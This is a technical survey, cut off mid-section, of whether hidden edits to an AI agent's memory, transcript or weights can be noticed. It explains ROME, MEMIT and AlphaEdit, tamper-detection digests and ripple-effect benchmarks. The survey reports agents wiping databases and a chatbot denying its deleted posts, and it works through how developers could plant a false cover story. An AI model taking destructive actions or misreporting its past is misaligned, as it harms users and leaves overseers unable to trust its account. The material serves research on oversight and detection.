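# Whether hidden corrections to an AI's memory or weights leave detectable inconsistencies

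## What a hidden correction is and what it means to notice one

An AI system built on a large language model gets information about its own past only from material that its developers can edit. Part of this material is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. The rest is text. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the software around it resends the earlier conversation each time. The model's context is everything it is given when it answers, including that conversation. Many systems also have a stored memory, made up of records kept outside the model that the software adds to the context in later sessions. A hidden correction is a change to the weights, the context or the stored memory that nobody tells the system about.

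Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that a model that suspects tampering may alter its behaviour, so researchers who doctor a transcript to test a model need it not to notice. Someone investigating an accident, however, wants such a change to be noticed.

### The deleted table

In a hypothetical case, a company lets an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) manage its customers' databases. A customer wants some old rows deleted, but the agent misreads a date filter and deletes the customer's entire table. The developers fix the fault. They also replace the deletion in the record with a disk failure, without telling the agent.

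The false disk failure is made up, but the accident is realistic enough. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Mallett (2026) reported that the coding agent Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds and then produced an apology.

The deletion can leave traces in four places. The agent's context holds the command it issued, the database's reply and any reasoning it wrote before acting. Its stored memory may hold a summary of the job, or a lesson from it about checking date filters. The weights hold no trace unless the developers later train the model on transcripts of the job or on text that discusses it. Traces in the outside world include the database's own log, the missing table, the customer's email and the support ticket.

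Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent's "record" from its "world" in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. The record is everything the agent sees: the task, its past actions, the receipts it got back and its reasoning. The world is the state those actions produced, such as database rows and files. The record describes the world, but nothing guarantees that the description is accurate. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) uses the term "healed history" for a record with its errors repaired in place. If the error also changed the world, the healed history is paired with a damaged state, a combination that ordinary runs would not produce.

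The disk story is more convincing than a record that the job went well, because it explains the missing table. The agent's first query would contradict that record. But a failed disk should also have destroyed other tables, set off a hardware alert and led somebody to order a replacement. These are the edit's ripple effects, the other facts that must change for the new one to fit with the rest.

Even within the stored memory, correcting one item may require many changes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists the places where a single item can leave derivatives: raw dialogue logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn, stores it shares with other agents, and audit records. Deleting only the visible entry leaves these derivatives in place.

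An AI system can deny its past without having been corrected, though. CBS News reported that in July 2025 the team behind Elon Musk's chatbot Grok deleted several posts in which it had made antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Reporters asked Grok about the posts the next day. According to Newsio (2025), it denied ever making such comments and also said it had no direct access to its post history. The deletion was public, so it was not a hidden correction. If Grok really could not see the posts, that is enough to explain the denial.

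### Ways to make the correction, and reasons for it

Developers can change a model's weights in three ways. One is knowledge editing, which changes a particular fact that the model states, usually through a small, direct change to the weights. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (the Eiffel Tower, is in the city of, Paris). An edit succeeds if a prompt containing s and r now retrieves a new object o′ instead of o. Ideally, paraphrases of the prompt also retrieve o′. In the example of the deleted table, s is the lost table, r is the cause of its loss, and the edit replaces the agent's mistake (o) with a disk failure (o′).

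Synthetic document fine-tuning takes more work. The developers generate many documents, such as incident reports, hardware tickets and a post-mortem about the disk, that all treat the chosen claim as true, then train the model further on them. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour. It might remove the model's knowledge of the deletion, but it would not teach the model the claim about the disk.

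When an agent has already done damage, its developers can alter text more easily than weights. They can cut the delete command from the transcript, or replace the database's reply with an error message. They can also rewrite the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. A prefill is text in a model's own turn that the model did not write. Or the developers can alter only the stored memory, which takes very little skill. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes tests of agent memory in which a language model edits the records, under instructions to keep each one fluent and "never mention that something was removed".

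The published reasons for making silent changes are mostly routine. Lin and colleagues give three for removing stored memories: cleaning up after an attack, correcting an error, and carrying out an authorised deletion request. Privacy is the obvious reason for a deletion request. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tests whether agents drop a personal detail, such as what somebody studied at university, when a user asks them to. It compares their answers to the same question with and without the request in the conversation, to distinguish agents that forgot the detail from agents that never stored it.

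Agent software also shortens long histories, repairs them after a failed step and passes them to other agents, and each of these operations determines what happens to the mistakes in them. Developers may edit a chain of thought to give a model the reasoning of a stronger one, or to remove steps that could lead to unsafe output. They edit weights to update outdated facts, although the same tools can plant fake news. Unlearning can target behaviour as well as facts. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) removes deceptive behaviour from models, but reports that ordinary fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can reverse the removal.

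Testing is another reason to hide a change. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes safety evaluations that insert misconduct into a model's earlier turns to see whether the model continues it. Telling the model about the insertion would spoil the test.

### Coherence, noticing and outside detection

Three questions about a hidden correction are easily confused. The first is whether the edited system is coherent, meaning that its answers about the disk, the other tables and the backups are all consistent with the correction. The second is whether the system notices the correction, either unprompted or only when asked. The third is whether an outsider can detect it. The outsider may have access to only the system's outputs or to its weights as well, and may or may not have a copy of the original.

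The answers can differ because each observer has different evidence. If the agent's context and memory both match the disk story perfectly, the agent has nothing to notice, but an auditor who kept a fingerprint of the old transcript would still catch the change at once. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, tested this kind of check. Their software computes a short fingerprint, or digest, of the stored conversation after each turn and checks that it still matches before the next turn. It is practically impossible to find two texts with the same digest. The software caught 126 of 126 alterations for each model they tested and raised no false alarms. This result doesn't depend on the model's abilities, because the check doesn't use the model.

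This check fails if whoever keeps the digests also does the editing. In the case of the deleted table, the developers would normally do both, so the auditor needs a digest that they cannot replace. The check also cannot establish that a record was true to begin with, a limit that Giovanny and colleagues state as "integrity is not truth". If the developers had entered the disk failure that same night, before anything computed a digest, the false record would always pass the check.

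A system can also be incoherent and notice nothing. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares ways of implanting a false fact and finds that direct weight edits fail to implant robust beliefs, while training on synthetic documents often gives beliefs that carry over to related questions and hold up under challenge. So coherence depends a great deal on the method. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) suggests a reason, at least for two well-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, which it finds suppress retrieval of the old fact but leave the knowledge itself in place. An outsider with access to the weights may be able to use this kind of incoherence to detect an edit. The classifiers in *Has this Fact been Edited?* label facts as edited or unedited from a model's internal states or its output probabilities. They don't need the original model for comparison, or a report from the edited model that something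 is odd.

What an agent can notice also changes as it works. In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) altered the stored memory of a web-research agent partway through its tasks. When they changed the plan just after the agent had recorded it, the agent followed the false plan without objection. When they altered a fact several steps after it had been established, the agent often caught the change because the search results behind that fact were still in its context. Once the agent had cleared its context, it never recovered from an altered fact. The researchers give no rates, and they call changes of this last kind undetectable in principle. That seems too strong, because the agent could run the search again.

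A model can also drift away from inserted text and back towards its usual answer without reporting that the text was foreign. Wang and colleagues call this resistance and measure it separately from detection, meaning an explicit report that the text was altered.

### How to score a detector

A detector's true positive rate is the share of altered cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of unaltered cases it wrongly flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of unaltered cases the detector passes. Guessing gives 50%, however rare the alterations are. In their main tests, Wang and colleagues asked models whether they had written the earlier text themselves, and gave them no room to reason before answering. Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions that went against its preferences, depending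 on where the insertion sat, and none of the untouched text. The top of that range gives a balanced accuracy of roughly (35 + 100) / 2 = 67.5%. The model missed most of the insertions, but there was good reason to take its flags seriously. A detector that caught 70% and wrongly flagged 35% would have the same balanced accuracy but be much less useful. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. Under the strongest prompting they tried, the same model caught 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

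Some detectors produce a score and let the user choose the threshold for an alarm. Researchers often report their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen altered case scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Again, 50% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect separation. A high AUROC does not guarantee usable alarms. Giovanny and colleagues cite behavioural signatures that separated attacks well in evaluation but, in deployment, almost always flagged harmless use that followed the same pattern.

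All of these measures leave out how common alterations are. Suppose somebody has altered 1 record in 1,000, and a detector catches 35% of altered records with a false positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 records, 100 are altered and the detector catches 35 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 records. That makes 1,034 alarms, of which 35 are right:

35 / (35 + 999) ≈ 3.4%

Catching every altered record at the same false positive rate would raise the share of correct alarms to only about 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% while still catching only 35% of altered records would raise it to about 26%. Because the false positive rate matters so much, small tests are hard to rely on. A run of 300 harmless cases with no false alarm is still compatible with a false positive rate of about 1%. The cruder pattern-matching defences that Giovanny and colleagues tested, which look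 for suspicious wording, flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions. At 1 alteration in 1,000, fewer than 3 in every 1,000 of their alarms would be correct, even if they caught every alteration.

Those numbers apply to a search through a large archive. An investigator who already has reason to doubt a particular record can trust an alarm much more. If there were a 50% chance before the test that someone had doctored the deleted-table record, an alarm from the first detector would raise it to about 97%.

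### The experiment that seems to be missing

No published study appears to have directly tested whether an agent notices when developers erase the evidence of its real fault and substitute a false account. In the closest work, Pakhomov and colleagues took 319 moments at which an agent using tools to fill in a grid had entered a wrong value. They saved the record and the environment at each moment and had two other models, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5, continue from there, changing the record between versions. With the original history, the models got 50% of the next few outstanding entries right. Adding a note with no content made no clear difference, while a truthful note that identified the error and gave the correct value raised the figure to 66%. When the researchers instead rewrote the agent's own action so that it appeared to have entered the correct value, while the grid still held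 the wrong one, the figure fell to 44%.

So a cleaned-up record can do practical harm. The results don't show whether either model noticed anything, because the researchers scored the finished grid, and a model that spotted the mismatch but failed to fix it would score no better than one that missed it. Nearly two-thirds of the loss fell on entries other than the falsified one, and the researchers have no mechanism to explain that. Both models were also continuing a history that a different model had produced. For auditors, a clash between the record and the world is weak evidence of tampering, because among 1,074 unedited runs that agents had declared finished, 393 still held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed as entered.

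Other experiments replace something simpler than a fault. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's fourth answer in a 15-turn conversation with a confident falsehood, without marking the change. GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted the falsehood, and Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 0.1% of the later turns. When the same falsehood was presented as a verified retrieval, Gemini's rate was 68.2%. The first two rates are less reassuring than they look because the falsehoods concerned subjects like arithmetic and geography, where a model can fall back on what it learned in training. The agent that deleted the table has no independent knowledge of what it did on Tuesday. A model can also reject a false claim without realising that somebody put it there.

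Studies that ask models about tampering mostly use altered preferences and reasoning steps. They measure prefill awareness, a model's ability to tell its own earlier output from inserted or altered output. Napa and colleagues found "only very modest detection accuracy" for edited chains of thought. Tests on the weights mostly concern facts about the world and rarely cover a model's own conduct.

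## How a fact is rewritten directly in a model's weights

The best-known methods of knowledge editing replace the object o in a triple such as (the Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle) with a new one, o′. They compute a change to a small part of the model's weights and add it to those weights, without further training on text. Their designers chose which weights to change based on a theory about how a model recalls the old object.

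### A layer as a store of keys and values

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token separately. The MLP turns the token's vector into an intermediate vector k, multiplies k by a matrix of weights, W, and adds the output, v = Wk, to the token's vector.

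*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the matrix W as a memory that holds many key-value pairs. On this view, the key k identifies the subject and the value v carries what the model has learned about it. Attention blocks in later layers then copy this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

### ROME step by step

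Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), begins by finding a layer to edit, using a procedure called causal tracing. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 factual prompts. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the model's normal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text) at one token and one layer. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject brought back 8.7 points, and the MLPs accounted for much more of the effect there than attention did. The researchers therefore chose to edit an MLP in the middle layers.

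ROME then computes the key by running the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short snippets of text and averaging the k that the chosen layer produces at the name's last token. These models process text from left to right, so k cannot depend on words after the name. "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle has a height of" therefore use the same key.

ROME finds the new value before changing any weights. It replaces the MLP's output with a vector and adjusts that vector until the model completes the prompt with o′. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

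ROME then writes the pair into the matrix:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here W is the original matrix, W′ is the edited one, k is the subject's key and v is the new value. The term v − Wk is the gap between the new value and the layer's current output. C stands for KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys sampled from Wikipedia text, so it shows which directions the existing keys use most. The superscript T turns a column into a row. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that W′k equals v exactly. Among all matrices that satisfy this condition, W′ changes the layer's outputs for the sampled keys least, measured by squared error.

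### A two-dimensional example

Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, and W and C are both the identity matrix I, so the layer returns every key unchanged. The edit should make the layer return (0, 1) for the key (1, 0). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1. Multiplying the column (−1, 1) by the row (1, 0) and adding the result to W gives W′ with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

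| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit shifts each key's output by the vector (−1, 1) multiplied by that key's overlap with the edited key. In this example, the overlap is the dot product of the two keys, which is 0 for (0, 1) and 0.6 for (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose the key for the deleted table is (1, 0), and the developers change its value from the agent's mistake to a disk failure. The key for the server's disks is (0, 1). The false story implies that one of those disks broke, but their key still returns the same value as before. Another table with a similar name has the key (0.6, 0.8). Nothing happened to that table, but its value moves in the same direction as the deleted table's. The edit changes a value only if its key overlaps with the edited key, and two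 facts can depend on each other without having similar keys.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and C⁻¹ weakens the change along directions that many keys share, so the disturbance is usually milder than this. An edit can also change what the model says about related facts, because later layers compute with the new value. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. These claims fit a medical career, but the model made them up, and the researchers warn that edited models guess "plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence". Edits also work in only one direction, so after changing what the model says about the Space Needle, a second edit is needed to change what it names as Seattle's landmark.

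### Many facts at once, and protected facts

ROME changes one fact in one layer. MEMIT, the method that Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For each layer it computes

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

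where Δ is the amount to add to W, the columns of K₁ and V₁ are the new keys and values, and C₀ is a weighted version of ROME's C. MEMIT does not force the new values to come out exactly. It minimises the errors on new and old pairs together, and the weight in C₀ sets the balance between them. In the two-dimensional example with C₀ = I, the edited key would get only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5).

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) changes weights only in directions that the knowledge to be preserved does not use. It estimates the keys of that knowledge, K₀, from 100,000 Wikipedia triples. A projection matrix P then removes any part of the update Δ that would act on those keys, so that (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ and the keys return the same values as before. In practice the guarantee is approximate, because the method also treats directions that the keys use very slightly as unused.

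The small example shows that protecting one key can change the output for another. Suppose the edit must leave the output for the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. The edit can then act only along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to that key. Without AlphaEdit's extra stabilising terms, this gives a W′ with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) to itself. But it sends (0, 1), which the plain edit did not affect, to (0.75, 0.25). Protecting both keys would make the edit impossible.

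Protecting existing knowledge can also make the model's answers less consistent. If the protected knowledge includes facts about the server's disks, the layer must keep returning the old values for them, even though the disk story would need new ones to be consistent.

### Whether a fact has a location

ROME's success does not show that causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing results with edit success on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but ROME still worked. On a scale where 100% means the largest possible rise in the new answer's probability, it averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation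 in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised that only to 94.8%.

They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. This is close to a conjecture in the original ROME paper that any of the middle MLPs could hold any fact. The explanation implies that a successful edit is not evidence that the old fact was stored in the edited layer.

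The location also shifts with the wording of the question. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's city in GPT-2 XL to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how they phrased the prompt. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) added the noise to the words for the relation instead of the subject, and the trace pointed to attention blocks as well as MLPs. When they used ROME to edit GPT-J through the relation, the edits succeeded in every test of the relation but in only 31% of tests of the entity in the same triple.

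Results also vary among newer models. *Moir* (2026) reports that factual recall is concentrated in layers 8 to 17 in Qwen3-8B but in layers 2 to 8 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing success across layers in two models that generate text by diffusion instead of from left to right, and found a correlation of 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces formulas and verbal descriptions of general rules to earlier layers than worked instances of the same rules. An edit confined to a few layers might therefore change how a model states a rule without changing how it applies it.

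An edited model therefore probably still carries the old fact somewhere, as *One Mask to Rule Them All* found for ROME and MEMIT. The model can also process the new fact differently from one it learned in training. When Benz and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on Elon Musk's birthplace, "South Africa" first appeared at layer 39 in the unedited model. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the leading candidate at layer 24. This is a single example in an old model. The change can also show in the weights themselves. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recovered the new object of an edited fact from the weights.

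### What the standard tests check

Researchers usually check whether an edited model gives the new answer, whether it still does when they reword the question, and whether unrelated facts stay as they were. Most of the questions come from two datasets. The ROME paper uses 10,000 records from zsRE, a question-answering set, each with a statement, a paraphrase and an unrelated fact. zsRE is a weak test of unrelated facts because it draws them from a huge range of subjects, while the damage mostly falls on subjects similar to the edited one. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, with 21,919 records that each propose a false new object. It tests unrelated facts about neighbours, which are similar subjects that share the old object, such as Marseille when an edit moves Paris out of France.

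CounterFact's usual scoring counts an edit as a success if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, even if the model would answer with something else. A model that had lost all its knowledge would favour each object about half the time and score around 50% on all three tests. Scores near 50% on all three therefore suggest a badly damaged model rather than partly successful edits.

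The scores below are percentages for GPT-J. They come from the two papers by Meng and colleagues, from Fang and colleagues, and from a replication by Suresh and Hariharan (2026), *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*.

| Edits | New answer | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| ROME, one fact | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| ROME, 10,000 facts in sequence | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
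| MEMIT, 10,000 facts together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 facts in batches of 100 | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| AlphaEdit, 5,000 facts (replication) | 48.3 | 48.9 | 51.4 |

Even the good rows give little evidence of coherence. As Hase and colleagues note, the paraphrases always keep the exact wording of the subject, so they produce much the same key as the original prompt. The neighbour questions cover only facts that should stay the same, and none of the three tests covers another fact that should change as a result of the edit.

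In the deleted-table case, an edited agent could blame the disk however the question was worded, describe every other table correctly, and still say that all of the server's disks were healthy that night. It would pass all three tests, and only a test of ripple effects would expose the contradiction.

### Damage from repeated edits

The developers could try to make the story coherent by editing the broken disk, the alert, the replacement order, and the reverse of each, one at a time, but every extra edit raises the risk of damaging the model.

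A single edit can damage a model. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to place China on the continent of Antarctica, GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. This happened because the subject was a single token at the very start of the prompt. In that case, the denominator in ROME's update formula was about a thousand times outside its normal range, and so was the size of the update. Two comparable edits, one with a longer subject and one with the subject later in the prompt, did not cause this damage.

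More often, the damage builds up over many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that GPT-J's neighbour scores declined continuously as edits accumulated, and that the model also lost some of the earlier edits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked for the cause by splitting weight matrices into independent directions of different strengths. In Llama 3 8B, the few strongest directions held 5% of the total strength but were enough to recover about 63% of the model's original performance. The researchers then applied 2,000 MEMIT edits in rounds of 100. Performance held for roughly the first ten rounds and had almost entirely collapsed by the twentieth. By then, the strongest directions had turned nearly at right angles to where they began. When the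 researchers removed the part of each update that affected those directions, MEMIT could make 10,000 edits and the model still gave 83% of the new answers on zsRE.

AlphaEdit withstands more edits than plain MEMIT, but it also has a limit. Fang and colleagues found general abilities intact after 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the editing scores at 2,000 edits, but their edited models wrote incoherent text, which they could not fully explain. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested had fallen to about 50% on CounterFact. GPT-J's score for new answers was back at 98% by 10,000 edits, but they don't know whether that recovery is real. The method never worked on Phi-3 or Gemma-2, whose layers have a different structure.

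A cover story about one table would need perhaps dozens of edits, well below these numbers. Anand (2026) reports a subtler and more relevant harm in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, though it too appeared after 1,000 edits. Anand edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then asked it about unedited facts, giving it a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one with each question. Accuracy fell from 59% to 45% after MEMIT edits, and to 47% after gentle fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices. The LoRA model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had not changed. The conflicting documents make this a harsh test.

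Three of the five combinations of model and method Anand tried did far worse, dropping to the level of guessing on MMLU. One was AlphaEdit on the same Qwen model. In all three, the new answers still appeared 100% of the time and the check on neighbouring facts looked normal, so the standard tests did not reveal the damage. Suresh and Hariharan got good editing scores for AlphaEdit on a smaller Qwen model after 2,000 edits, but they did not test the model's general ability.

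The direction of the harm depended on the editing method. LoRA made the model more likely to keep its remembered answer when a document contradicted it, while MEMIT made it more likely to believe the document. If an agent with heavily edited weights found the real database log, whether it believed the log might therefore depend partly on how its developers had made the edits.

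## How far an edited fact spreads to the facts that depend on it

The standard tests of knowledge editing leave out the other facts that should change when one fact does. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) formally define these dependent facts in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They treat a model's knowledge as a set of triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. An edit δ replaces one triple, (s, r, o), with (s, r, o′). Its ripple effect, R(δ), is the set of triples that the model must add, change or drop to fit the world after the edit. The number of triples in R(δ) is the edit's severity.

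Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because it also changes the Colosseum's country and the city's language. Giving the musician Prince an extra brother changes much less. Edits to well-known subjects are usually more severe because a model has learned more facts about them.

### What depends on the deleted table

The disk story in the deleted-table case implies new facts, such as the loss of other tables, a hardware alert and a replacement order. It also conflicts with existing records. If the agent never misread a date filter, its tally of errors is one too high, and the developers had no reason to repair the filter code. The customer's complaint would have been about hardware, and a different team would have handled it. The lesson about checking date filters would no longer be based on anything that happened.

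Some of these facts follow more firmly than others. If the disk alone destroyed the table, the agent certainly did not. A replacement order is likely, though the company might keep spare disks. We can't tell whether the disk's supplier paid compensation. The severity of this edit therefore depends on how likely a consequence must be to count, which the formal definition doesn't specify.

### Why logic alone does not settle what should change

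Suppose an agent believes that a lost table was on disk 4, that a failed disk loses everything on it, and that the other tables on disk 4 are intact. An edit then adds the belief that the table was lost because its disk failed. These four beliefs cannot all be true. The agent could decide that the table was on another disk, that the failure was only partial, or that the other tables are gone too. Any of these changes would make its beliefs consistent, so the agent can't choose between them by logic alone.

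Philosophers call this the problem of belief revision. The classical theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It requires an agent to stay consistent and, when it must give up some beliefs, to give up those that explain and inform the least. Philosophers have proposed many ways of ranking beliefs by that standard but haven't agreed on one.

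Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, apply this problem to language models. They take Bayesian theories as their standard, which replace yes-or-no beliefs with probabilities. This makes it possible to calculate the consequences of an edit. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a replacement order at 90% after a disk failure and at 2% after a mistaken deletion. Before the edit, it gives the disk story a probability of 5%, so the chance of an order is

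0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4%

If the edit raises the probability of the disk story to 95%, the chance of an order should become

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 85.6%

If an editing method changes only the probability of the disk story, the agent still assigns a 6% probability to an order, when it should assign about 86%.

The 90% and the 2% are background beliefs, and nobody usually knows what those are for a given model. Two agents with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same edit. An edit can also leave several possible worlds open. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, which could mean both are American, both are Canadian or both are something else. Telling the agent only that it did not delete the table would have the same problem, because it leaves open what else destroyed the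 table, whereas the disk story at least gives a cause.

They raise two further problems for interpreting the experiments. A model has learned from the text of many authors and may imitate different speakers in different contexts, so an edit might fail to spread because it changed what only some of those speakers would say. Also, a rational agent with a job to do should not spend all its time reconciling its beliefs, so an agent that comes across an odd fact about the disks and carries on working isn't necessarily behaving badly.

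### A test with a calculated answer

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world out of facts from Wikidata, a public database, to get an exact standard of comparison. They made some facts depend on others, so that where a person studied affected their likely occupation. They then trained a small, 83-million-parameter language model on 204 million tokens of text about this world, and it memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same text to get the correct probability for each fact before and after an edit.

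After one edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, the Bayesian model's best guess at her occupation moved from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new place of study but did not update her occupation. Across all the edits that should have changed the answer to a dependent question, the language model always gave the edited fact correctly but gave the right dependent answer only 1% of the time.

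This failure is much clearer than any seen in tests on ordinary models, but the model was tiny and the researchers used only one editing method, a form of LoRA. They say a larger model might do better.

### Six kinds of dependent fact

RippleEdits, a test by Cohen and colleagues for models trained on ordinary text, covers only consequences that follow by fixed rules and lie within two steps of the edited fact. They wrote rules and question templates by hand for 54 relations, such as sibling and mother, and took the facts from Wikidata. The abstract reports 5,000 edits, but the three subsets add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. The average number of questions per edit ranges from about 19 to 27, depending on the subset.

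The questions fall under six criteria. In the researchers' example, an edit gives Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Prince example | Deleted-table case |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince | The disk's fault history now includes the lost table |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's | The maker of the part that caused the loss is now the disk's maker |
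| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Carminowe | The cause of the loss described in the support ticket is now the disk |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new brother | The cause also changes for the table's internal ID |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | The missing backup still contributed to the loss |
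| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | The table's owner is the same |

The RippleEdits researchers counted a question only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit and the edit itself had worked, so that they wouldn't blame the edit for errors the model already made. This filter left only 29% of the questions about recent facts for GPT-2 XL, but 94% of those about popular subjects for GPT-3. It also makes scores hard to compare. When *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* applied RippleEdits to 100 edits, between 18 and 99 of them passed the filter, depending on the model and method, so each score covered a different set of edits.

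Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND. MEND trains a second network to turn ordinary training updates into small edits. Average scores ranged from 38% to 66%, but these overstate the methods' performance because some criteria are much easier than others. On popular subjects, MEMIT averaged 49.6% with GPT-2 XL. It scored 100% on aliases and preservation but averaged only 24% on the other four criteria, including 6.7% on logical generalisation. Logical generalisation was especially hard for popular subjects. ROME with GPT-J scored 5.5% on popular facts, compared with 53.8% on random ones.

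ROME did better with larger models, up to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. But the best method was to leave the weights unchanged and state the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". With the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, this scored 82.5% on random facts, against 48.7% for ROME. Averaged over the three subsets, the advantage was 29 percentage points. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt, so much of ROME's failure comes from the way it puts the fact into the weights. A note in the agent's context about the disk might therefore produce more consistent answers than a weight edit, although an investigator could find the note.

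The researchers labelled 200 of LLaMA's failures after ROME edits. In 20.5% of them, the model gave the old answer. In 45% it abstained, with phrases like "unknown" or "a mystery", and in the other 34.5% it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. Most failures therefore showed that something had gone wrong without revealing what the model had known before. When the edited fact was in the prompt instead, 71% of LLaMA's failures were abstentions and only 11% were old answers.

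### Questions that chain several facts

*MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on multi-hop questions, which require combining two to four facts. One example asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The real answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and his employer, Pixar, is based there. Two edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The answer should now be Beijing, but to reach it the model has to combine both edits with the unedited fact that Watt worked at that university.

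The researchers chose only chains in which GPT-J already knew every individual fact. They had ChatGPT write three versions of each multi-hop question and counted a case as correct if GPT-J answered any of them correctly. They also ran the test with prompts that encouraged GPT-J to write out its reasoning. The table shows the percentage of cases GPT-J got right after invented edits, with one case edited at a time.

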